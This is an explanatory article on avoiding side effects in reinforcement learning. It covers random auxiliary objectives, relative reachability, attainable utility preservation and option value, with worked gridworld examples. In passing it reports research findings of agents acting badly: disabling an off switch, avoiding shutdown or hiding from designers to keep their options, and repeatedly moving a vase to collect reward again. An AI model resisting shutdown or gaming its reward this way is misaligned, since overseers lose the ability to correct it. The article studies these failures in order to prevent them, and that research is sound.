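# Random auxiliary objectives as a stand-in for unknown future human goals

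## Goals nobody has stated yet, and the value of keeping options

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns how to act from a numerical reward that its designers specify. The reward describes what the designers want at the time, as well as they can express it. People later find mistakes in it or move on to another task, and by then the system may have changed the world irreversibly. Random auxiliary objectives are one proposed guard against this. They are extra reward functions used only to measure what the system could still achieve, not to specify what it should achieve. The reasoning is that an action that leaves the system much less able to pursue a batch of arbitrary goals would probably also leave it less able to pursue whatever goal people turn out to have, so nobody needs to guess that goal in advance.

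*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes writing a reward function as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers supply a function, the agent works out the behaviour that maximises it, and the designers see the result and correct the function. Performance is measured by regret over the whole game, which is the shortfall against what the correct function would have yielded. Most errors add regret in only one round, as when a factory robot goes to the wrong place and someone then fixes the reward. But a robot that breaks an expensive machine adds regret in later rounds too, because the corrected reward is for widgets that the machine can no longer make.

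Side effects can matter even when the original instruction contains no mistake. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, when its next task may be to put flowers in that vase. They treat the present task as the first of two, with the second unknown and no reset of the room in between. On this view, a side effect is a change that the task did not require and that people may regret, and it matters because it may interfere with what they ask for next. Nobody can list all such changes beforehand, for much the same reason that classical AI ran into the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything an action does *not* change.

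### States, rewards and values

The usual model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R that assigns a number to each state (in some versions, to each pair of state and action), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount factor shrinks later rewards, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ². Krakovna and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step; with probability 1 − γ, it ends and the next task begins.

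The optimal value V_R(s) is the highest expected total of discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s under the reward function R. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, also call it attainable utility, a more descriptive name because it measures what the agent is able to achieve. The action value Q_R(s, a) is the same total if the agent takes action a first and behaves optimally afterwards. Much of the work on side effects also assumes a do-nothing action, or no-op, written ∅, to compare acting with not acting.

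Suppose a world has two states, vase whole and vase broken, and a broken vase can't be mended. The reward function R gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the vase whole, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Then V_R(whole) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and V_R(broken) = 0. When the vase is whole, doing nothing has an action value of 10, and smashing the vase has an action value of 1 because it earns only the current step's reward.

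### Option value in economics

Economists encountered this problem when studying conservation. In 1967, John Krutilla argued for public protection of places of natural beauty because markets give nobody a reason to provide them. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in certain cases, reduce a project's net benefit and justify restricting it. *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) made a parallel contribution.

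Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, sets the argument out in a few lines. A planner decides today whether to clear a forest for, say, a mine. Clearing brings a benefit B₀ now. Tomorrow the planner learns which of two conditions holds: with probability p, having cleared the forest is a loss (Bx, a negative number), and otherwise it is a gain (By). If the trees could come back overnight, the planner would clear today whenever B₀ was positive and put things right tomorrow if need be. They cannot, so today's clearing drags tomorrow's possible loss along with it, and the planner should clear only if

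B₀ > −pBx / (1 + r),

where r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The right-hand side is the option value of the standing forest. By has dropped out, because a planner who gets the good news can still clear the forest then. Nor does the argument need any fear of risk. The planner cares only about averages.

The same calculation works with the vase in place of the forest. Breaking the vase saves the robot a detour round the table, which is worth 1 unit. There is a 20% chance that people will later want the vase for a use worth 10. With no discounting, p = 0.2 and Bx = −10, so keeping the vase is worth 2, and the robot should take the detour. A reward function that covers only the box includes the unit saved by skipping the detour but omits the value of keeping the vase.

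In a stricter sense of the term, the vase has no option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) defines option value as the expected benefit of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, minus the expected benefit of the best choice made now, or E[max] − max E. This is the value of learning while the choice is still open. Whoever keeps the vase will either use it or leave it on the table, and nothing they learn will give them a reason to break it. Learning therefore doesn't improve any decision, and the 2 is just expected value. This changes if there is a later reason to break the vase, for example if the glass will sell for 3 as scrap next year, whether the vase is broken now or then.

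| Plan | No scrap value | Scrap worth 3 next year |
|---|---|---|
| Break the vase now | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Keep it, then choose without learning anything | 2 | 3 |
| Keep it, learn whether people want it, then choose | 2 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 |
| Value of learning | 0 | 1.4 |

On today's averages, breaking the vase is worth 4 and keeping it is worth 3. For a person who expects to learn whether people want the vase, the value of keeping it rises to 4.4, so that person should keep it. The forest formula also gives this increase of 1.4, since breaking the vase yields 3 instead of 10 if people want it.

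Environmental economists often call this narrower quantity quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes it from two similar quantities. The first is the value of being free to break the vase later without having learned anything, which is 1 in the scrap example. The second, from investment theory, is how much better the best plan with waiting and learning does than the best now-or-never plan, which is only 0.4 here. Option value in the broad sense is the value of keeping a choice open because later wants are uncertain. It also includes the plain 2, and the case for avoiding side effects needs only this broad value. Quasi-option value may be small anyway. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as counting the forests'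 benefits to the rest of the world. The chapter also notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can learn anything from it.

The closest economic relative of the AI problem concerns tastes. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, study a planner who does not know what people not yet born will like. Society uses up a fixed stock of something like oil, and at a random date its utility changes, rising to 1 + α times its old level with probability q or falling to 1 − β times that level. If the two balance out, so that q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β) = 1, the best plan is identical to the plan for tastes that never change. That is an awkward result for anyone who thinks that doubt about future preferences is itself a reason to conserve. Fisher's definition helps to explain it. The change of taste rescales the worth of the remaining oil without altering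 the best way to use it, so the news has no decision to improve. For the planner to hold back more, the possible rise in value must outweigh the possible fall, which is how a vase that nobody wants today comes to be worth 2. The other route is for the possible goals to call for different actions, as a wish for flowers and a wish for scrap glass do. (With something people also value intact, such as a landscape, the planner may end up conserving more or less than under certainty, depending on the numbers.)

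### When does a random goal predict the real one?

The forest planner has a probability and a price, but the designers of an AI system have neither for most of the things it could disturb. The proposal replaces the forecast with a prior over goals, a probability distribution D over reward functions that contains no information about people. D might give every state an independent random reward. Krakovna and colleagues use a simpler distribution, in which the goal is to reach a single state chosen uniformly at random.

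Write H for the reward function that people will come to hold. An action a in state s, compared with doing nothing, changes the attainable utility of a goal R by

Δ_R = Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅).

For R drawn from D, when does Δ_R predict Δ_H? Designers can estimate Δ_R for as many random goals as they have computing time for, but they cannot estimate Δ_H, because H does not exist yet or nobody has been able to write it down. The prediction can fail because Δ_R is large for a change that doesn't matter for H, which makes the agent needlessly cautious, or because Δ_R is small for a change that ruins the chance of achieving H.

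The two-state vase suggests that the idea has some promise. Each random goal assigns one reward to "whole" and another to "broken", drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the average optimal value of a state as the mean of V_R over such draws. With γ at 0.9, this is 6.5 for the whole vase and 5 for the broken one. Breaking the vase lowers the optimal value by up to 10 for the half of the goals that favour the whole vase. It raises the value by at most 1 for the other half, because an agent with a whole vase could have smashed it one step later anyway. So the average falls, even though nothing in D is about vases. But the result depends on D. Turner and colleagues note that the dead end has the highest average value under a distribution with all its weight on a dead-end state.

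If an agent can quickly undo an action, the action can change the optimal value of any goal by only a limited amount. A proof in the appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* covers two states that can each reach the other with certainty, in k₁ steps one way and k₂ the other. For every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), where k is the larger of k₁ and k₂. With γ at 0.9, the bound is 1 when k is 1 and about 2.7 when k is 3, compared with a ceiling of 10 for an irreversible change. The bound applies to H too, provided that the model's states include whatever H is about.

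Irreversible actions are the hard cases, but a robot can't avoid all of them, since even crossing a room wears the carpet. Random goals help somewhat here because the futures available to the agent depend on its state, not on the goal used to score them. Each future is described by the discounted time a policy spends in each state, and V_R(s) is the highest score that R gives to any future available from s. An action that removes half of these futures has a fair chance of removing the one that scores highest under H. But an action that removes only one will barely change the average across random goals, even if that future was the only one with a high score under H. Whether the values of unrelated goals move together in practice is therefore an empirical question, and recent work still treats it as a working assumption. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) justifies the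 approach by saying that actions with large effects on many auxiliary objectives "likely" have large effects on the true one.

### Preserving or maximising, and whose ability

Rewarding an agent for increasing a measure of ability leads to very different behaviour from rewarding it for keeping that measure steady. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person eating a meal. Once the food is gone, no later task can involve it, so an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible has an incentive to take the plate away. They call this interference, which means that the agent prevents something that would otherwise have happened, for reasons unrelated to its current task. Their remedy is to compare the outcome with a baseline, a default course of events such as the agent doing nothing. The agent gets full reward if later tasks are as achievable as they would have been under the baseline.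 Since the person would have finished the meal anyway, saving the food earns no extra reward.

Maximising an ability is more worrying when the ability is the agent's own. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains informally that shutdown and redirection both leave fewer goals attainable, so an agent with any unfinished goal has a reason to avoid them. An agent rewarded directly for its own options would have that reason whatever else it was doing. Preservation has a milder form of the same problem. If the designers will switch the agent off by default, hiding from them raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone does not discourage this. *Conservative Agency* therefore penalises gains as well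 as losses, arguing that the designers must remain able to correct the agent.

That argument involves a second party, but the formulas above include only what the *agent* can achieve, V_R. Protecting this makes sense in the game of repeated corrections, because the agent will carry out the corrected instructions. But people also do things for themselves. Suppose the robot puts the vase, unbroken, on a shelf that only the robot can reach. Its own attainable utility for flower arranging hardly changes, but a person who wanted to arrange the flowers herself can't use the vase until the robot brings it down. Measuring her loss would require a model of her actions and how well she uses them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli neither assume nor model another agent in their 2020 experiments, though they cite a method, empathic deep Q-learning, that preserves optimal value for another agent in the same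 environment.

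## Penalties for making states unreachable

One way to keep an agent's options open is to reward it for staying able to return to its starting state. Alongside its main policy, the agent learns a reset policy whose only goal is to reach that state. The agent loses reward when the reset policy would take longer to get there or can no longer do so. This approach, called reversibility, amounts to a prior over goals that puts all its weight on returning to the starting state.

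Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) objected in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* that a penalty for making the starting state unreachable is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Breaking the first vase already incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking the other ninety-nine adds nothing. The same problem arises in any task that requires an irreversible step. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after the first egg it could set fire to the kitchen without increasing the penalty. The penalty also encourages the agent to interfere with people, since a person who eats lunch makes the starting state unreachable too.

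### Counting the states that an action puts out of reach

Relative reachability, the replacement that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, takes every state of the world as a possible goal. The reachability of a state g from a state s is

V_g(s) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from s to g. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. This is the attainable utility of a goal that pays 1 on arrival at g and nothing otherwise, so the method in effect uses one auxiliary objective per state. There is also an undiscounted version, the highest probability of ever getting to g, which ignores how long the trip takes.

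The penalty compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′, for instance the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_g max(V_g(s′) − V_g(s), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states. The 2018 version used the plain sum, and the 2019 revision divides it by |S|. Only losses count, because the max sets any gain to zero. The agent then maximises its primary reward minus β times d, where β is a weight that the designers choose. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed in the same period, generalises the formula by replacing single states with arbitrary reward functions.

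The paper's appendix gives the example of a room with two vases, which has four possible states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. If it then breaks the second, it can no longer reach three of the four states, and the penalty rises to 3/4. With a discount factor γ, the penalty for the first breakage is (1 + γ)/4, or 0.475 when γ is 0.9, because one of the two lost states was one step away and so counts as γ instead of 1.

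Breaking the second vase does add to the penalty, as it should, but only half as much as breaking the first. In a room with any number of vases, breaking k of them leaves the agent able to reach 1/2^k of the original states, so the penalty is 1 − 1/2^k. That is 0.5 for one vase, 0.875 for three and 0.999 for ten. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is slightly less than twice the penalty for breaking one. If β is just large enough to make the agent go around the first vase, it is too small to make it go around the second, assuming the detours are equally long. Relative reachability therefore only partly fixes the fault in reversibility, because each irreversible change halves the number of states left to lose. The 2018 experiments could not show this because each world contained only one movable object.

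### Sushi, a vase and a choice of baseline

The penalty depends on which state is chosen as s′, and the first candidate is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this choice in a small sushi restaurant laid out as a grid, where a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after every action of the agent and a person at the far end eats it. Once the person has eaten the dish, many states that used to be reachable no longer are, and the agent is penalized for all of them. To avoid this penalty, the agent interferes by pushing the sushi off the belt.

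The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start, an idea Krakovna and colleagues took from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's 2017 work on low-impact AI. The person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen.

But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase breaks. An agent penalized for *any* difference from the baseline will take the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own earlier effects like this is called offsetting. Undiscounted relative reachability gives no incentive to offset, because an intact vase can still be broken later, so no state has become unreachable.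 Discounting restores the incentive. If getting the vase onto the belt and over the edge takes three steps, the broken-vase state has a reachability of 0.73, compared with 1 under the baseline, and the agent is penalized for the difference at every step while the vase stays intact.

A third candidate is therefore the stepwise inaction baseline from *Conservative Agency*, which is the outcome that would follow if the agent did nothing in place of its latest action. Once the vase is on the floor beside the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt.

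Krakovna and colleagues tested these ideas in 2018 with an agent that learned by trial and error, although the penalties were computed with full knowledge of the world. Besides the two belt worlds, they used a third in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't move it again. On the longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where it can still move it. The agent got 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per move, and a hidden score subtracted another 10 if the box ended up in the corner. The short route therefore gave a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the long route gave 43 on both.

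Neither route allows the agent and the box to return to where they started (the agent can push the box back, but then it is standing on the wrong side of it). A reversibility penalty is therefore the same for both routes, and the agent never settled on the longer, safe one, whatever the weight. With relative reachability, it took the safe route for every β between 0.05 and 2. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline was the only combination with which the agent behaved well in all three worlds, averaged over five runs each. With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi away. With a penalty on the plain distance between object positions, it put the vase back on the belt.

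The team repeated the comparison for the 2019 revision and included the stepwise baseline. Their summary, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, attributes interference and offsetting to the choice of baseline, though a different measure of deviation could suppress them. It attributes the cornered box to the measure, and no choice of baseline prevented that. With discounted relative reachability, the agent now put the vase back under the inaction baseline and passed all three tests under the stepwise baseline. The agent with the reversibility penalty passed the sushi test only because the starting state of that world is unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty was always at its maximum and gave the agent no reason to prefer any action. The summary also covers a world with an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. The agent disabled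 the switch when the penalty covered only losses of reachability, as in the formula above, and left it alone when the penalty also covered gains. However, penalizing gains can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

### Deriving the penalty from an unknown second task

Relative reachability began as a formula based on intuition. Victoria Krakovna, the lead researcher, called it "a bit ad hoc" in an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive something like it from their view of side effects as damage to an unknown second task.

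The first task ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the second comes from a prior over goals F. Since F is uniform over single states, F(g) = 1/|S| for every state g, and arriving at g earns a reward of 1. The expected value of the second task, seen from the state s in which the first one stops, is an average of reachabilities. The agent receives this as an auxiliary reward:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ_g F(g) V_g(s),

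where D(s) is 1 if the task has finished in s and 1 − γ otherwise. β now expresses how much the future task matters relative to the present one. Reversibility is the special case in which F puts all its weight on the starting state. Goals of the form "reach this state" are a narrow class, but Krakovna and colleagues expect them to cover most others, since an agent that has kept each of two vases whole can also carry out a task that needs both.

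On its own, this reward produces interference. The paper shows this with a two-state example, which can be read as a simple version of the sushi world. In state 0 the sushi is on the belt, and in state 1 someone has eaten it. By default the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and stays there, but the agent can keep it in state 0 by holding the sushi back. There is no primary reward, so any departure from the default is interference.

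If the sushi has been eaten, only goal 1 is still achievable, and the agent gets (1 − γ)βF(1) per step. Discounted and added up from the first step onwards, this comes to

γβF(1).

If the agent holds the sushi back, it can reach goal 0 at once and goal 1 in a single step, and the total comes to

γβ(F(0) + γF(1)).

The second total is larger whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ at 0.9, the agent lets the person eat the sushi only if the prior makes "eaten" at least ten times as likely a goal as "uneaten". With γ at 0.99, the value that the paper's exact agents used, the ratio must be at least a hundred. A uniform prior gives a ratio of one. The threshold is so high because letting the person eat the sushi makes goal 0 unreachable, while holding it back only delays goal 1, and a delay reduces the total very little when γ is close to 1.

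The remedy is a reference agent. Imagine that the baseline policy (doing nothing, say) has run from the start for as many steps as the real agent has acted, and has arrived in state s′. A future task is drawn, and both agents set off for its goal, one from s and the other from s′. The real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived, and whichever gets there first has to wait. If they need n and n′ steps, the reward is worth γ^max(n, n′). In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome, this equals

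min(V_g(s), V_g(s′)).

Goals that the default course of events would have made unreachable now contribute nothing, because V_g(s′) is zero for them. In the two-state example, the reference agent is in state 1 from the first step onwards and cannot return to state 0. Letting the person eat is still worth γβF(1), but withholding the sushi is worth only γ²βF(1), so the agent no longer gains by interfering under any prior. In general, the reward for a goal can never exceed γ^n′, and an agent that follows the baseline policy receives exactly γ^n′ for every goal at every step, so no other policy can do better.

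Maximising the filtered reward is the same problem as minimising the relative reachability penalty. For a goal g, that penalty was max(V_g(s′) − V_g(s), 0), which equals V_g(s′) − min(V_g(s), V_g(s′)). The first term depends only on the imagined baseline run, which the agent cannot influence, so the agent can reduce the penalty only by increasing the second term, which is the filtered reward. This derivation gives the older formula a justification it lacked. It also explains why only losses count. The agent earns nothing for creating new options, because the reference agent would not have had them.

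The argument fails when events are random. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and knocks over the vase, and that, as in the formulas, the person's arrival is drawn separately for the real run and the imagined reference run. Without discounting, an agent that always protects the vase gets credit for vase-related goals in 90% of cases, because the vase survives that often in the reference run. An agent that doesn't intervene gets credit only when the vase survives in both runs, which happens in 81% of cases. The agent therefore has a reason to stop the person. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the same random seed for both runs, so that the person arrives in both or in neither. This works in a simulator, but nobody has the seed outside one, and the paper leaves that problem open.

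### The door

The revised paper on relative reachability favoured the stepwise baseline, but the 2020 paper rejects it. This baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whether or not the agent does anything at the moment it lands, so a comparison with inaction at that moment shows no difference. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which uses a model of the world to simulate the agent staying idle from both the state after its action and the state that would have followed if it had done nothing. The penalty compares the two outcomes, so it counts the breakage when the agent lets go of the vase.

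Now suppose the agent's task is to go to the shop. It has to open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the broken vase is the default outcome. The penalty then doesn't reward closing the door, so the agent goes to the shop and leaves it open.

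*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version. A car must accelerate to reach its destination. Once it is moving, the default of doing nothing would take it through a red light and into a pedestrian, and the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to depart from that default by braking.

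In both stories the agent should offset, which means undoing an effect of its own that was only a means to the task. The inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode encourages this, because in it the door never opened and the vase is still standing. The 2020 paper therefore returns to that baseline. With discounted relative reachability, the three baselines compare as follows.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase taken off the belt | Door left open |
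|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes it away | Stays off | Agent closes it |
| Inaction since the start | Person eats it | Agent puts it back | Agent closes it |
| Inaction at the last step | Person eats it | Stays off | Agent leaves it open |

No row is right in every case. Opening the door was incidental to the task, while saving the vase was its purpose, and a baseline contains no information about which is which. Krakovna and colleagues use the primary reward to make that distinction. They say designers should reward the agent at every step during which the vase is whole, rather than once for lifting it off the belt. The agent would then lose more reward by putting the vase back than it would avoid in penalties. The original reward was flawed anyway. Krakovna told AXRP that in her first version of this world, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect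 the reward again. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) identify three problems with this remedy in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the finished state regardless of side effects. Many tasks have no finished state and give reward along the way. An agent rewarded for as long as the task stays done also has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, argued that people ask for a cure for cancer because of everything that will follow from it, and no designer can write all of those consequences into the reward. An agent that treats them as deviations from a world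 without the cure has an incentive to deliver something that technically meets the request but that nobody can use. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and had no good answer.

Her forum post suggests, as a compromise, restarting the imagined do-nothing history each time the agent earns a reward. After the agent saves the vase, the baseline is a world in which the vase is already off the belt. Until then, the agent still has a reason to close any doors it has opened. This requires that the agent earn rewards only when it has really accomplished something. Restarting would also ease another problem with counting from the start, which is that a world in which the agent has never acted becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been acting.

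Penalties that compare the agent's actions with inaction assume that "doing nothing" is well defined and a sensible baseline. For a car on a motorway, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that an agent driving the car would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the baseline outcome is a wrecked car. They also stress that a baseline only has to describe what happens without the agent, and need not be safe or wise. This answers the objection that inaction is a bad policy, but the spill still goes unpenalized. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction rollouts also assume the agent does nothing after its next action, so they assess an agent that is about to jump as though it could do nothing about the landing.

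### What happened when the agent had to estimate reachability

The 2020 experiments reused the sushi and box grid worlds and included a room in which a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. They also added two small grid worlds based on the warehouse puzzle Sokoban. Soko-coin-2 has two boxes and two coins, and Soko-coin-3 has three of each. The agent has to collect all the coins, and it can do so faster by pushing boxes into places from which they can't be retrieved. Coins disappear when collected, so the task itself is irreversible.

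Krakovna and colleagues compared an agent with no auxiliary reward, an agent rewarded for reversibility, and agents with the future-task reward, which they estimated from a sample of ten possible future tasks. For each agent, they tried eight values of β between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest that still let it finish its task. They computed the future-task reward in two ways. In the exact version, they calculated the distance to each goal. In the learned version, they used a universal value function approximator, a small neural network that takes a starting state and a goal state and estimates how reachable the goal is from the start. They trained the network on goals drawn from 100 stored states that the agent had visited. The table gives the average number of interferences (for sushi) or side effects (for the rest) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training.

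| World | No auxiliary reward | Reversibility | Future task, exact, no baseline | Future task, exact, with baseline | Future task, learned, no baseline | Future task, learned, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.04 | 1.04 |

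The exact version behaved as the theory predicts, including interfering in the sushi world when it had no baseline. Reversibility did not help wherever the task required an irreversible step. The learned version matters for anything larger than a toy problem, and its results are mixed. On Soko-coin-2, side effects rose from 0 with exact values to 0.53 (± 0.09) with learned ones, which is still about a quarter of the level with no auxiliary reward. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the learned version avoided about two thirds of the side effects.

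Even in the vase room, where a single detour avoids the vase, the learned agent broke an average of 0.12 vases per episode. Random exploration had been switched off by then, so it did not cause the breakages. The average would be the same if six out of fifty training runs had produced an agent that consistently walked into the vase.

The gap between the exact and learned versions may not come entirely from errors in the network. The learned agents also had a lower discount factor (0.95 against 0.99), a tenth as many training episodes on the coin worlds, and a looser rule for choosing β, which allowed them to lose up to 10% of the primary reward. No experiment separates these causes. Still, the method needs the distance from every state to every goal, so it can only be approximated in large worlds, and the only known approximation lost part of the protection in a world with two boxes.

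One NeurIPS reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper wondered why anyone who already had the optimal policy for every possible goal would still need help specifying rewards. The same reviewer asked whether the agent would ever cook the eggs for breakfast if a later task might be to bake a cake. It will if the weight β is low enough, and the rule for choosing β guarantees that the agent finishes its task. But designers have to find β separately for each task by trying values out. Lindner and colleagues warn that if designers start with a high weight and lower it step by step, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which builds on attainable utility preservation, replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs.

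Another reviewer objected that a robot in a museum would need a future task for every statue, and that a sample of tasks would miss some, whereas reversibility covers them all. This objection is weaker if each goal is a complete state of the world. If every combination of whole and broken statues is a possible state, about half of any uniform sample of goals will require a given statue to be whole. The objection is stronger when the task itself has irreversible steps, because these make most of the goals unreachable from the outset, as the coins do, and only the few remaining goals can protect the statues.

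### Learning which goals to count

A uniform prior over goal states gives equal weight to a room where the chair has moved two inches and a room where the cat is alive. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that people value the reachability of some states far more than others, and proposed weighting each state using human feedback. The 2020 paper makes the same suggestion for F, the distribution of future tasks, but neither paper tested it.

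Commenters on Krakovna's forum post discussed how well counting options works without such weights. Armstrong wrote that an agent needs to know that a pedestrian's death is bad while a pigeon's taking flight is fine. Krakovna replied that counting options already separates the two, because hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options. Koen Holtman asked whether the same method could choose between driving over one human, some number of pigeons and some number of cats in the way that people would want. Krakovna conceded that impact measures probably need some information about what people want, but she hoped that an agent could learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

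She went further in a 2021 interview with AXRP, saying that an impact measure probably could not be both useful and free of human values. She thought values could enter through the weights on the goals and through the description of the world used to express them. In her view, that description should be as coarse as possible while still distinguishing whatever people care about. For example, it should treat a red vase and a green vase as different states, but treat two arrangements of the air molecules as the same state. If an agent learned such a description from ordinary household tasks, weights might be unnecessary. She was unsure whether any of this would be easier than teaching the agent human values directly, and thought the most likely advantage was that people could inspect a separate "do no harm" term in the reward.

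A learned prior would change which goals count, but V_g(s) would still measure how well the agent can reach them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026) contrasts itself with the future-task method on this point. It seeks to prevent harm to the people in an AI system's care, and observes that the futures the older method protects are "the agent's own options".

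## Preserving the ability to pursue random rewards in small gridworlds

Relative reachability treats each possible future goal as reaching one particular state. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) allows any reward function as a goal. Alexander Turner developed AUP as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and in *Conservative Agency* he and his colleagues tested it with reward functions that assign a random number to every state and so contain no information about what people want.

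Turner designed AUP for the repeated game in which designers correct the reward function after seeing the agent's mistakes. The agent cannot calculate how much of the corrected reward it will be able to collect, but it can calculate this for a set of made-up rewards and avoid actions that change the results.

### How the penalty works

The designers supply the primary reward R and a finite set of auxiliary objectives, R₁ to Rₙ. For each auxiliary objective, the agent compares its attainable utility after an action a with its attainable utility after one step of doing nothing. It then adds up the differences:

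Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Doing nothing therefore always has a penalty of zero. The penalty uses absolute values, so a gain counts as much as a loss of the same size.

The raw sum depends on arbitrary units. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 leaves the best behaviour for each goal unchanged but makes the penalty 100 times as large. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by

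Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

the total attainable utility if the agent does nothing, which grows by the same factor. This does not cover every change of units, since adding a constant to all the rewards raises the scale and leaves the differences alone. Designers can avoid that problem by dividing by the penalty of some mild action instead. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

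The weight λ has the same role as β in relative reachability. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designers' belief about how badly they may have misspecified the primary reward R. The effect of λ depends on the scale of R, so designers who double R must also double λ to get the same behaviour.

In the two-state vase example with γ at 0.9, each goal in a large batch gives each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Half of the goals give more reward for the whole vase, and smashing it lowers their attainable utility by 3 on average. The other half give more reward for the broken vase, and smashing it raises their attainable utility by only 0.3 on average. The penalty is therefore 1.65 per goal, the scale is 6.35 per goal, and the ratio is 0.26. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, smashing the vase subtracts 0.17 from the agent's primary reward. The agent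 will still take the short cut if it is worth more than that.

The average size of the changes can never be smaller than the size of the change in the average. Here the average size of the changes is 1.65, and average attainable utility falls by 1.35. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an informal guide to the experiments, Turner uses this fact to argue that the penalty mainly reflects changes in the agent's power, meaning its average ability across goals. Small shifts in its ability to achieve many individual goals, such as those from moving around or nudging an object, add less to the penalty.

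In a small world, the agent can learn all these quantities by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the agent adjusts its estimate for each goal:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [Rᵢ(s, a) + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)].

The maximum is over the next action a′, and the learning rate α sets how far each new observation moves the estimate. With 30 auxiliary objectives, the agent keeps 31 tables, one for each objective and one for R_AUP, and updates them all at every step.

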